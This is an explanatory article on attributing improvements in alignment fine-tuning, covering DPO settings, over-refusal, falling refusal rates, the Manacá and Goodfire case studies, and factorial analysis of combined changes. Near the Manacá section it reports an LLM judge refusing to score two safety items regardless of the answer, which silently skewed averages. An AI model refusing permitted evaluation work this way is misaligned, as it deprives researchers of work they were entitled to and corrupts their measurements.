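# Attributing gains when several settings change at once in alignment fine-tuning

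## What changes when a model is fine-tuned again?

Alignment fine-tuning takes a language model that has only learned to continue text and trains it further to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. The first attempt rarely produces the model its developers wanted. It may refuse harmless requests (over-refusal), give in to a user who asks twice, or lose a skill it had before. The developers look at the failures, guess at causes, change the training and run it again, often changing several things at once. If the new model behaves better, they still don't know which change was responsible, and finding out is called attributing the gain.

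A *configuration* is the full set of choices behind a training run: the method, the data, the starting model, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and the numerical settings. A *run* is one training of one configuration with one *seed*, the number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the order of the data. A retrain usually begins again from the same starting model with a changed configuration. A *combined retrain* changes two or more settings from the previous run.

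### Three ways to fine-tune

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with answers that developers consider good, raising the probability the model assigns to each successive token (a word or part of a word) in those answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that SFT uses the same loss, the quantity that training minimises, as pretraining. The only change is that developers mask out the prompts, so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them. SFT gives the model examples of what to write but no direct signal about what to avoid.

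In reinforcement learning from a reward, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The score often comes from a reward model, a second network fitted to people's judgements about which of two answers is better. In mathematics and coding it can come from a program that checks the result. A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a model pushed hard enough against it will find answers that score well and are bad. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

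$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities over answers differ, and is zero when they agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this difference.

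Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: for any reward, the best model under the penalised objective gives each answer its old probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for $r$ expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities. They put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of how likely a person is to prefer one answer to another, and the awkward rescaling term cancels, because it is the same for both answers to a prompt. What remains is a loss on pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

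$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

averaged over the pairs. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gap $\Delta$ starts at zero, where the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, and the loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer more than the starting model did. Developers watch the product $\beta\Delta$ during training under the name of *reward margin*. It contains beta, so the same reward margin in two runs with different betas means two different gaps.

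### The settings

*Towards Spec Learning* (2026) lists a complete DPO configuration, which it used unchanged on seven datasets to train the open model Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct. Its values give an idea of how large these settings usually are.

| Setting | What it controls | Value in *Towards Spec Learning* |
|---|---|---|
| Beta | How strongly the loss holds the model to its starting point | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | The size of each weight change | 0.000005 |
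| Epochs | The number of passes through the data | 3 |
| LoRA rank | How many adjustable weights the run has | 32 |
| Data | Which behaviours the model learns, and in what proportion | about 1,000 preference pairs |

A learning rate that is too low barely changes the model, while one that is too high makes it lose abilities it had. The right value depends on many other factors. Lambert reports that the developers of OLMo 2, an open model, used a peak learning rate of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT. The developers of its successor, Olmo 3, used an SFT learning rate five to eight times higher than OLMo 2's, partly because they packed several examples into each training sequence. Each update then averaged over more text and was less noisy, so larger steps were workable.

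More epochs mean more updates from the same data, and at some point the model starts to fit the quirks of its examples. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) tried one, two and three epochs of preference training, and one epoch worked best for every method it compared. This doesn't settle whether the three epochs in the table are too many, because the number of updates also depends on the size of the dataset. Three epochs on a thousand pairs, in batches of 16, give fewer than 200 updates, and a large dataset passes that number early in its first epoch.

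LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the model's own weights alone and trains small matrices that it adds to them. Take a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows. It has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA adds to it the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one, and the rank is the width of the thin one. At rank 32 the two together have about 262,000 entries, or 1.6 per cent of the original. A higher rank gives training more room, and it also changes which learning rate is suitable. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) swept nine learning rates at each of nine ranks. With Adam, a widely used optimiser, the best rate on mathematics data fell from 0.001 at rank 2 to 0.0003 at rank 32 and 0.00007 at rank 512. A team that went from rank 32 to rank 512 there and left the learning rate alone would be training at about four times the best rate, and might well conclude that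 high ranks are bad. (The data were mathematics and code, not preference pairs, so the direction is a better guide for alignment work than the exact figures.)

The data mixture probably matters most. Lambert ranks the data and the initial model well above the choice among DPO-like algorithms. In safety work, over-refusal depends directly on the balance between examples that refuse dangerous requests and examples that fulfil borderline ones. Parts of a mixture can also interfere with each other. Lambert notes that training on both NuminaMath and MetaMath, two open mathematics datasets, can give a worse model than training on either alone, because they mark the final answer in different ways.

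### Why beta and the learning rate are hard to separate

Evidence supports the textbook view that a small beta lets the model move far from its starting point and a large one keeps it close. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that reducing beta improved two 7-billion-parameter models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, until beta became too small. Beta also affects style. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), answers grew longer as beta fell.

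The loss itself complicates the picture. Its slope with respect to the gap is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

which at the start of training, where $\Delta = 0$, is exactly $-\beta/2$. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimiser, multiplies the slope by the learning rate and takes a step of that size. Halving beta therefore shrinks the first step exactly as halving the learning rate would. Later the two settings part ways, because beta also determines how wide the gap must become before the slope fades and the model stops moving.

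*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model using SGD at a fixed learning rate, with four betas from 0.0005 to 0.01 and five seeds for each. The first gradients were proportional to beta to within about 2 per cent. The model barely left its starting point at the smallest betas, where the textbook reading predicts it should move furthest. The final KL divergence per token was 0.83 at a beta of 0.002 but only 0.54 at 0.01, so the distance first rises with beta and then falls. In Kruzhilov's account, the peak sits at about 4.6 times the slope below which training effectively stalls. That stalling point depends on the noise in the updates, the decay of the learning rate and the length of training. Changing the learning rate schedule or the number of epochs should therefore shift the peak, and the same cut in beta could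 move the model further from its starting point in one configuration and hold it close in another.

He also compared two runs with the same product of beta and learning rate. One used a beta of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and the other used a beta of 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.0005. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 14 percentage points.

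These were small models, all trained with LoRA, and the effect is clearest with SGD. Most preference training uses AdamW, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients and so removes much of beta's influence on step size, except when beta is very small. At a beta of 0.1, the effect on step size may be slight. Beta and the learning rate still both affect how far the model moves. Beta determines where the pull fades, and the learning rate and number of epochs determine how close the model gets to that point. The effect of changing one is therefore likely to depend on the value of the other, which statisticians call an interaction.

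Researchers vary in how carefully they account for this dependence when tuning. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) names the peak learning rate and beta as the most sensitive settings, and searched two values of each. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) chose the learning rate first, with beta at 0.1, and then tried four betas at that rate. This takes few runs, but the learning rate was chosen to suit a beta of 0.1, so another pair may work better. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) tried several learning rates at every beta and kept the best for each, which takes many more runs but avoids favoring betas that suit one particular learning rate.

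### The training cycle

Most alignment work is iterative. A team trains a model, evaluates it, studies the failures, forms a hypothesis about the cause, changes the configuration and trains again. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a process on a computer. The training data may contain too many refusals. The learning rate may have been too high, or the model may have been trained for three epochs when two were enough, so that it learned to react to the word "kill". Beta may have been too low to preserve the starting model's better behaviour on such requests. Each explanation is plausible and easy to address, so the team makes all the changes and retrains once.

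Teams often change several settings at once because separate runs take so much compute. Lambert puts the compute for developing a training recipe at 10 to 100 times that of the final few runs, and the team behind Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on 7-billion-weight models. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think, the SFT stage alone took four runs, one for each candidate learning rate. Each run occupied 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 9,200 GPU-hours, before roughly half a day of evaluating, merging and checking the results. Testing four suspected causes one at a time takes four runs, while testing them together takes one. If the team's aim is a working model by a release date, applying every plausible remedy at once is a reasonable bet.

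Sometimes settings should be changed together. A higher LoRA rank needs a lower learning rate, so a run that changes only the rank puts the higher rank at a disadvantage.

### Improvement and attribution

After changing several settings and retraining, a team can check whether the new configuration is better than the old one by testing models from both on the same prompts, preferably with several seeds each, since two runs of one configuration also differ by chance. Working out which change made it better depends partly on how models that nobody trained would have scored. If beta and the learning rate both changed, measuring beta's contribution at the old learning rate requires the score of a model with the new beta and the old rate.

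A user of AlpacaEval 2 has good reason to choose the one of Kruzhilov's two configurations that wins by 14 points. But the configurations differ in both beta and learning rate, and the two scores are not enough to determine how much of the gain came from each.

A team with only one model to release can stop once it knows whether its changes worked as a whole. Attribution matters when the team has to carry changes over to the next model. Lambert notes that the best beta depends on the model and its data, so the next project will have to choose it again. A team that knows only that the whole set of changes worked has to reuse all of them, including any that did nothing or did harm.

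*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) makes four complaints about machine learning papers, one of which is that they fail to identify the sources of their gains. Researchers propose many tweaks at once and omit the *ablations*, the runs that remove or revert one part of a configuration to measure its contribution. Sometimes a single tweak produced the whole gain. The paper then appears to represent more work than it does, and readers believe they need every tweak. The main example comes from language modelling, where Melis and colleagues found that better tuning of numerical settings explained a series of published improvements that researchers had credited to new network designs. With equal tuning, the plain LSTM, a design hardly altered since 1997, performed best.

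Some recent work still changes several settings at once. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026), which uses DPO for document retrieval rather than alignment, reports what it calls a beta ablation. Accuracy rises from 79.5 to 85.5 to 92.0 per cent as beta increases from 0.5 to 1 to 3, and the paper attributes the gain to the stronger constraint keeping the model close to its starting point. But the number of epochs also increases, from 500 to 1,000 to 2,000. Longer training would explain the gain just as well, and it was certainly having an effect, since the DPO loss fell from 0.69 to 0.35 over the 2,000 epochs. Another run with a beta of 0.5 and 2,000 epochs would have helped separate the effect of beta from that of longer training.

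Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and concede that it can be impractical when compute is limited. Researchers can also learn from robustness checks and from reading a model's errors closely.

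## How do researchers find out why an alignment fine-tune failed?

Researchers write down the symptom precisely, list the causes that could plausibly produce it, and look for an observation that would distinguish between them. They make that observation before changing any setting. They start with observations that cost almost nothing compared with retraining, such as spending an afternoon reading fifty of the model's answers.

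When the model refuses to explain how to kill a process on a computer, the cause could be the data, the number of epochs, the learning rate or beta. If the starting model also refuses, the fine-tune did not create the problem. If the starting model answers but a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the end of the first epoch refuses, the later epochs did not cause the refusal. Asking how to "stop" the process shows whether the word "kill" matters, and searching the training data shows how often that word appears next to a refusal. None of these checks needs a training run. Only new runs can separate a high learning rate from a low beta, because their effects look much the same. But a team that has already ruled out two causes has two fewer changes to combine in its retrain.

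Researchers can make the same before-and-after comparison inside the network. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) use a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into more readable features. They first select the features that differ most between the model before and after a problematic fine-tune. Researchers can use these features to form hypotheses, but they still need to test them.

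| Symptom | Rival causes | Observation that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Training metrics improve but answers don't change | The preferred answer is still too improbable to appear; the prompt format differs between training and use; the trained weights are not active | Generate answers to the training prompts in the exact training format; record the preferred answer's own probability |
| The model refuses harmless requests | Refusals dominate the data; training ran too long; the refusal detector miscounts | Test saved checkpoints; read the answers that the detector flagged |
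| Answers grow longer | Preferred answers in the data are longer; the model drifted too far; the model fails to stop | Compare lengths within pairs; see which prompts get longer answers; count answers that hit the length limit |
| Preferred answers become less probable during DPO | The two answers in a pair are too alike; the rejected answer was already very improbable | Sort the pairs by each property and train briefly on the subsets |
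| A safety score doesn't move | The model is no safer; the judge refuses to score some items | Count the scored answers for each item |

### Better metrics, same answers

During DPO, the training code feeds the model the two stored answers in each pair and records the probabilities it assigns to them. The code uses these probabilities to compute the reward margin and the training accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has gained more probability relative to the starting model than the rejected one has. The model generates no text at this stage. In use, it generates its own first token, and the rest of the answer depends on that token. A refusal that began with a probability of one in a million can become a thousand times more probable and still appear in only about one in a thousand answers.

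A mismatch between the prompts used in training and those used in deployment produces the same symptom, or a worse one. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) describes an adapter (the small matrices that LoRA trains) trained without a block of prompt text that the deployed agent always received. The adapter lowered the agent's reward from 0.349 to 0.296. A later version did better, which the paper attributes both to including the text in the training pairs and to filtering those pairs.

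Small models can be very sensitive to prompt format. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) put four factual questions to a half-trained Portuguese model. The model gave the tokens it wrote an average probability of 0.656 in the format it was trained on, but 0.347 in three chat formats it had never seen. In those unfamiliar formats, one answer about photosynthesis turned into a description of a photo. Four questions are a small sample, but a team that evaluates a model in the wrong format could easily mistake the format mismatch for failed training.

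Researchers can separate these causes by having the model answer the training prompts in exactly the training format. If the new behaviour appears only on these prompts, the training worked and the problem is in the prompts or in generalisation. If it doesn't appear even there, researchers next check whether the preferred answers have become more probable. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents*, across 16 DPO configurations, that check was a better guide to choosing a checkpoint than the margin or the accuracy.

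### When preferred answers become less probable

The check is necessary because the gap that DPO widens can grow while both answers lose probability, if the rejected one loses more. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured this in Pythia-410M, a small open model. The log-probability margin, without the factor beta, grew by 14.45. The preferred answers fell by 11.90 log units, which made them about 150,000 times less probable, and the rejected ones fell by 26.35. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found a fall on test data too, so it isn't confined to the training examples.

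Earlier work blamed limited model capacity, many training examples, many tokens per answer, and the SFT stage before DPO for the drop in the preferred answer's probability during DPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested some of these causes by removing them. They trained three models on a single prompt with one-word answers, and the preferred word still lost at least 0.21 in probability in every setting. Its probability also fell when they skipped the SFT stage. Limited capacity was the only proposed cause they had not removed, and it is unlikely to explain the drop because one prompt with a one-word answer demands little of a model with eight billion weights.

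Researchers attribute the fall in the preferred answer's probability to its similarity to the rejected answer. If the model represents the two in much the same way, making one less probable also makes the other less probable. Whether this does harm depends on which answers gain the lost probability. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because variants such as a lower-case "yes" gained. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never", however, often made "Yes" much more probable.

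The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models on pairs of answers. When only one answer in a pair was a refusal, it was the preferred one. The models were already fairly safe, so both answers were refusals for over 70 per cent of the prompts. Although the loss alone would have suggested a successful run, the refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma 2B.

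A rival explanation is the squeezing effect. A model's probabilities must sum to one, so when training lowers the probability of an improbable answer, most of the lost probability moves to the output that was already most probable, and all other outputs become less probable. In Pythia, the log-probability of the most probable output rose by 5.85, while those of preferred, rejected and unrelated answers all fell. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that the effect is stronger when the rejected answer is already improbable, as it usually is late in a DPO run. For models that also read images, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) likewise attributes the problem to "easy negatives", which are rejected answers that the model was already unlikely to write.

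These accounts disagree about which pairs do the damage, near-twins or pairs with a hopeless rejected answer, so a team can test them on its own data. Razin and colleagues scored every pair by

$$\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and the rejected answer. A higher score means more similar answers. They then trained separately on subsets of 512 pairs, taken from five points between the lowest and the highest scores. The order matched perfectly. The most similar pairs made the preferred answers lose the most probability, and the least similar pairs made them gain. Counting how many edits turn one answer into the other predicted nothing of the kind.

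Answer length confounds this test. A long rejected answer makes $H^-$ large, so high-scoring pairs tend to be those in which the rejected answer is the longer one. Longer answers are also less probable as a whole, so the subsets probably differ in the rival cause, squeezing, as well. This makes the result weaker evidence against squeezing than it looks. A cleaner test would sort the pairs by a length-corrected similarity and, separately, by the rejected answer's average probability per token.

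Razin and colleagues corrected for length in their safety experiment, where they kept only the 5 per cent least similar pairs and the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Cutting the data to a twentieth might also help because it can mean far fewer updates. But training only on pairs of two harmful answers, which can make up at most 30 per cent of the data, still lowered the refusal rate, so a small dataset does not by itself prevent the drop.

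Mouiche and Bahi tested the squeezing explanation by weakening the push on a rejected answer once it became improbable. The preferred answers then gained 1.2 log units instead of losing 11.9. Extra SFT beforehand did not help (they lost 12.2), which suggests that a poor starting point was not the cause. But the method also keeps the training loss from flattening out early, so the preferred answers get a stronger push for longer, which may explain part of the improvement. Similarity and squeezing may well both contribute, with similarity mattering from the start and squeezing dominating later.

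### Longer answers and needless refusals

When answers grow longer, the preference data is the obvious place to look for the cause. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that DPO lengthened OLMo 2's replies to short greetings from about 20 to 34 tokens. They matched the change to similar training pairs. In one pair, the user asks whether the model speaks Spanish, and both answers say yes, but the preferred one adds several sentences offering help. It is plausible that such pairs caused the change, but the only evidence is their similarity to it, because Xiao and Aranguri did not retrain the model without them.

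Too small a beta could also explain the longer answers, since answers lengthened as beta fell in the experiments described earlier. The two causes can work together, because a weak constraint toward the starting model can exaggerate any preference for length in the data. If the data are responsible, answers should lengthen most on the kinds of prompt whose preferred answers are longer. If a small beta has let the model drift, answers to nearly all prompts should lengthen, and more so at later checkpoints. An answer that runs on until it hits the length limit suggests that the model no longer ends its answers reliably.

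When a fine-tuned model refuses harmless requests, researchers should first read its answers, because many evaluations detect refusals by searching for stock phrases and can miscount them. They can then check the mix of training data and test saved checkpoints. If the model refused too much from early in training, the data probably contains too many refusals, but if the problem grew steadily, the model may have trained for too long.

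### Manacá-1B-Instruct-2

The Manacá report, published in October 2026, describes several rounds of failure and repair in enough detail for readers to check what each round could show. Manacá is a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.72 billion weights, built at Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing. After ordinary instruction tuning, it refused only 1 to 3 per cent of harmful requests. Menezes and colleagues tried DPO three times, twice on the model's first generation and once on its second.

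The first attempt used preference pairs from an existing Portuguese dataset, with no answers written by Manacá. It over-optimised and brought no improvement. The second attempt paired refusals with the model's own harmful answers, set beta to 0.1 and trained twice. A short round of 24 steps barely changed the metrics. A longer round of 153 steps reached a training accuracy of about 1 and a reward margin of 1.03, but the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. The third attempt, on the new model, used about 28,400 pairs from other developers and did not improve safety either.

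A margin has no maximum, so the margin of 1.03 in the longer round cannot be perfect, although Menezes and colleagues call it that. The preferred answers, which were refusals, contributed 0.85 of it. If the log follows the usual convention, dividing by beta gives a gain of 8.5 log units, so the refusals became about 5,000 times more probable. The same calculation shows that the harmful answers became about six times less probable. A drop in the probability of the preferred answers therefore doesn't explain the failure, and raising that probability doesn't guarantee that behaviour will change.

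The researchers checked the model on four training prompts, and it never produced the trained refusal. (The paper reports this as "complied 0/4", which in context must mean complied with its training.) They also loaded the adapter separately instead of merging it into the model's weights, which rules out the possibility that rounding during the merge had erased a small change.

They attribute the failure to a strong habit of complying and too small a dataset, but undertraining fits the log just as well. At a margin of 1.03, the slope of the DPO loss is still more than half its initial value, so this run had not finished. Continuing the run and sampling answers along the way would have distinguished the two explanations. Recording the probability of the first word of a refusal would also have shown whether the model was moving toward refusing.

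Safety training was a separate round of SFT that mixed refusals of harmful requests, helpful answers to benign ones, and general instruction data. There were three successive versions of this round, followed by a scan of six runs. The table lists what differed at each step, including differences calculated from the paper's figures. Each safety score counts correct refusals out of 16 harmful requests, and each over-refusal score counts refusals out of 34 harmless ones.

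| Step | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short to long DPO round | Learning rate doubled; epochs from 2 to 3; steps per epoch from 12 to 51 | Margin from 0.006 to 1.03; no held-out refusals after the long round |
| Earlier mix to v2 | Harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465, giving 1,539 refusals; general share from about 49 to 10.6 per cent | Over-refusal nearly doubled, to 17 |
| v2 to v3 | General examples from 200 to 1,700; whole dataset from 1,884 to 3,384 | Over-refusal from 17 to 8; safety from 16 to 14 |
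| v3 to v4 | Helpful examples from 145 to 280, with crisis examples repeated | Over-refusal from 8 to 4; safety from 14 to 15 |
| Scan from 10 to 60 per cent general data | General examples from about 200 to 2,730; whole dataset from about 2,020 to 4,550 | Over-refusal 11 at 10 per cent, 3 at 40, 2 at 50 and 4 at 60; safety 16 up to 30 per cent, then 15, 14 and 15 |

The difference between the two DPO rounds can't be attributed to a single setting. The learning rate and the number of epochs changed, and the jump from 12 to 51 steps per epoch means that the amount of data or the batch size changed too. The effect of moving to v2 is almost as hard to attribute, because the harmful prompts became more numerous and varied while the share of general data fell sharply. The three DPO attempts don't show that DPO cannot make Manacá safe, since they used different preference pairs and, in some cases,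 different starting models, and the safety SFT used different data again.

From v2 to v3 the developers changed only the number of general examples, and over-refusal halved. This supports crediting the added examples, but it doesn't show that their *share* of the data mattered, because the dataset also grew by 80 per cent, so three epochs meant more updates. (The counts for v3 give a general share of 50.2 per cent, slightly above the paper's 48.7.) From v3 to v4 the developers changed both the number and the kind of helpful examples, and the gain was a difference of four requests.

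Menezes and colleagues designed the scan to isolate the effect of the share of general data. They fixed the refusals at 1,539 and the helpful examples at 280, and added general data until it made up the desired percentage of the mixture. This is much better than the trial and error before it, and over-refusal falls substantially as the share rises from 10 to 40 per cent. But the largest mixture contains about 2.25 times as many examples as the smallest, so the length of training rises with the share. Training all six mixtures for the same number of updates would remove the difference in length, although the model would then see each refusal fewer times in the larger mixtures.

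Menezes and colleagues also report a turning point at 40 to 50 per cent, after which over-refusal rises again, from two refusals to four. But two runs with nearly the same data differ by just as much. By the paper's counts, v4 used 1,700 general examples and the scan's 50 per cent run used about 1,820, with everything else equal, and they scored four and two refusals respectively. Menezes and colleagues trained only one seed per point and call the finding exploratory, which seems right.

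The evidence for the safety SFT as a whole is stronger. On a larger test of 218 harmful requests, v4 refused 97.2 per cent, up from almost nothing, and its refusal rate was clearly higher than those of four other Portuguese models in confidence intervals and paired tests. Here too, reading the answers showed that the automatic detector had made mistakes. It had marked six answers as failures to refuse, but four were refusals in unexpected wording. One was a real failure, and the paper does not explain the sixth.

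Their last finding concerns the LLM judge, Anthropic's Claude, which they used to grade answers to a set of questions that included six on safety. For two of those six, Claude refused to give a score, whatever the answer. The interface returns such a refusal as a normal response rather than an error, so the software dropped the two items and averaged the remaining four. This had happened in all eight of the project's earlier reports, and nobody had noticed.

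The same two items were missing for every model, so the ranking was still fair, though it was based on only four questions. The fault would be worse if a judge refused only when an answer was harmful. A model's worst answers would then be missing from its average, and a retrain that made it safer could even appear to lower its score. The project's reports now print the number of scored items and the number of judge refusals beside each average. Any team that sees an unexpectedly flat safety score should check those numbers before changing the training.

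### Removing the suspected data

Manacá's developers inferred the cause from changes in the mixture. Xiao and Aranguri, working with the interpretability company Goodfire, traced a harmful behaviour to particular training examples and then removed those examples. During DPO, OLMo 2 7B had learned to comply with some harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction about format. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire's web version of the work, gives the example of a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words. The model complied in 95 per cent of samples, but always refused when the word limit was removed. The SFT model that preceded it always refused both versions of the request.

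To find the responsible pairs, the researchers collected 150 prompts on which only the DPO model gave a harmful answer, and only with the added instruction. They ran its harmful answers and the SFT model's harmless ones through the SFT model, averaged the internal activity over each answer, and took the difference between the two averages for each prompt. The mean of these 150 differences is the probe, a direction inside the model that corresponds to the change in behaviour. They then computed a direction for each of the 378,341 preference pairs in the same way, subtracting the rejected answer's average from the preferred answer's, and ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched the probe. The top-ranked pairs are the ones suspected of causing the change, and many of them were harmful requests where the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused.

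The researchers then edited 30,000 pairs, kept all other settings the same and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. On 120 harmful requests with added instructions, the model trained on the unedited data gave harmful answers 7.63 per cent of the time.

| Edit to 30,000 pairs | Harmful answers, random pairs | Harmful answers, pairs ranked highest by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them | 6.67% | 2.86% |
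| Swap preferred and rejected | 4.96% | 1.66% |

Removing the suspect pairs and retraining cut the behaviour by 63 per cent, to a rate of 2.86 per cent. A retrain like this confirms that the removed pairs together contributed to the behaviour under this configuration. It doesn't show that each pair was harmful, or that they were the only cause, since some of the behaviour remained.

The column of random pairs makes the result credible. Removing 30,000 pairs also shrinks the dataset and shortens training, which alone might weaken anything the model learned from DPO, but random removal accounts for only about one point of the nearly five-point fall. Swapping random labels, however, lowered the rate to 4.96 per cent, so almost half of the reported 78 per cent reduction came without knowing which pairs caused the problem. Wrong labels probably weaken everything the model learns from DPO, including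 the useful parts, and scores on a mathematics test dropped by about four points after either kind of swap.

Random removals also give a rough idea of how much one retrain differs from another. Removing 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 random pairs gave rates of 6.78, 8.18 and 6.67 per cent, a spread of 1.5 points. The paper's error margins are smaller, at about half a point, but they reflect the choice of prompts and not the randomness of training. Removing the suspect pairs had an effect much larger than the spread, but the probe's lead over simpler methods was not much larger. Ranking the pairs by an LLM judge's toxicity ratings brought the rate down to 3.61 per cent, and with only 3,000 removals the judge did better than the probe, at 3.48 per cent against 5.13. The experiment is therefore good evidence that bad pairs caused the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the probe is the best way to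 find them.

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, show that such a retrain can mislead without the control. They fine-tuned an Olmo 3 model on 25,000 SFT examples, ranked the examples by their supposed influence on seven behaviours, removed the top 10 or 25 per cent and trained again. For most behaviours this did no better than removing random examples. In one test they removed more and more of the examples that a judge had linked to the habit of presenting both sides of a question. The habit faded steadily, but it faded just as fast when they removed examples at random.

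Targeted removal did reduce refusal, unlike the other behaviours. Rosser and Lee suggest that SFT teaches a few behaviours and only brings out others, which the model had already learned as part of acting like an assistant. For instance, stripping all bold type from the training answers did not make the model use bold less often, and training on coding problems alone still produced several of the behaviours. If they are right, a removal may fail because the ranking missed the responsible examples or because no small set of examples is responsible. They checked the first possibility on a mixture in which half the data was known to be bad, and removing examples according to their best ranking eliminated the bad behaviour completely. Their model approximated the full Olmo 3 SFT with less compute, so the result may not carry over to larger runs.

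Goodfire has since moved the search to before the training run. Its *predictive data debugging* looks for behaviours that a preference dataset is likely to strengthen or weaken, as an alternative to a "guess-and-retrain loop". On Dolci, the roughly 260,000 preference pairs used for Olmo 3, DPO improved general performance but made models more likely to comply with certain harmful requests. Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops Olmo, reports that Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs that reward compliance. The search also found a greater tendency to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a behaviour that developers would be unlikely to test for. This kind of work requires access to the preference data, the intermediate checkpoints and the training recipe, and few developers publish all of them.

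## What can one retrain with several changes show?

When a retrain combines several changes, comparing it with the previous run gives one number, the difference between their scores. But the changes can have many separate effects on that number.

Suppose a team has a model that scores 60 out of 100 on a held-out evaluation, a test not used for training, tuning or choosing between runs. The team suspects three causes and makes three changes: A lowers the learning rate, B raises beta, and C adds general data to the training mixture. The team retrains once with all three, and the new model scores 72. The table gives the score that each of the eight possible configurations would have earned, alongside two alternative sets of scores. Assume that scores don't vary with the random seed.

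| Changes made | Score (invented) | Rival: only A matters | Rival: the changes work only together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A | 66 | 72 | 60 |
| B | 63 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 62 | 60 | 60 |
| A and B | 62 | 72 | 60 |
| A and C | 76 | 72 | 60 |
| B and C | 65 | 60 | 60 |
| A, B and C | 72 | 72 | 72 |

The team knows only the top and bottom rows, which are the same in every column. If only A matters, the lower learning rate produced the whole 12-point gain, and the team can skip collecting general data next time. If the changes work only together, dropping any one of them loses the whole gain. If the scores in the second column are right, the team should drop B, because A and C without B score 76, the highest of the eight configurations and one the team never ran.

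More test prompts or seeds would make the estimate of the 12 points more precise, but only running the missing configurations can separate the effects of the columns.

### Seven effects, one difference

Three on-off changes allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations, the baseline and seven others. Statisticians usually explain the differences among their scores with three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction.

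A *main effect* is the average change in the score from switching one setting, across the values of the other settings. The table has four comparisons for A, lowering the learning rate. This change adds 6 points when nothing else changes, subtracts 1 with the larger beta, adds 14 with the general data in the mixture, and adds 7 with both. The average is 6.5.

An *interaction* is the extent to which the effect of one change depends on whether another was made. For A and B it is the effect of A with B, minus the effect of A without B:

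$$I_{AB} = (y_{AB} - y_B) - (y_A - y_0) = (62 - 63) - (66 - 60) = -7$$

Here $y$ is a score, its subscript lists the changes made, and $y_0$ is the baseline. Swapping the roles of A and B gives the same answer. The three-way interaction is how much the third change shifts a two-way interaction.

| Effect | Comparisons in the invented table | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of A | +6, −1, +14, +7 | +6.5 |
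| Main effect of B | +3, −4, +3, −4 | −0.5 |
| Main effect of C | +2, +10, +2, +10 | +6 |
| Interaction of A and B | −7 without C, −7 with C | −7 |
| Interaction of A and C | +8 without B, +8 with B | +8 |
| Interaction of B and C | 0 without A, 0 with A | 0 |
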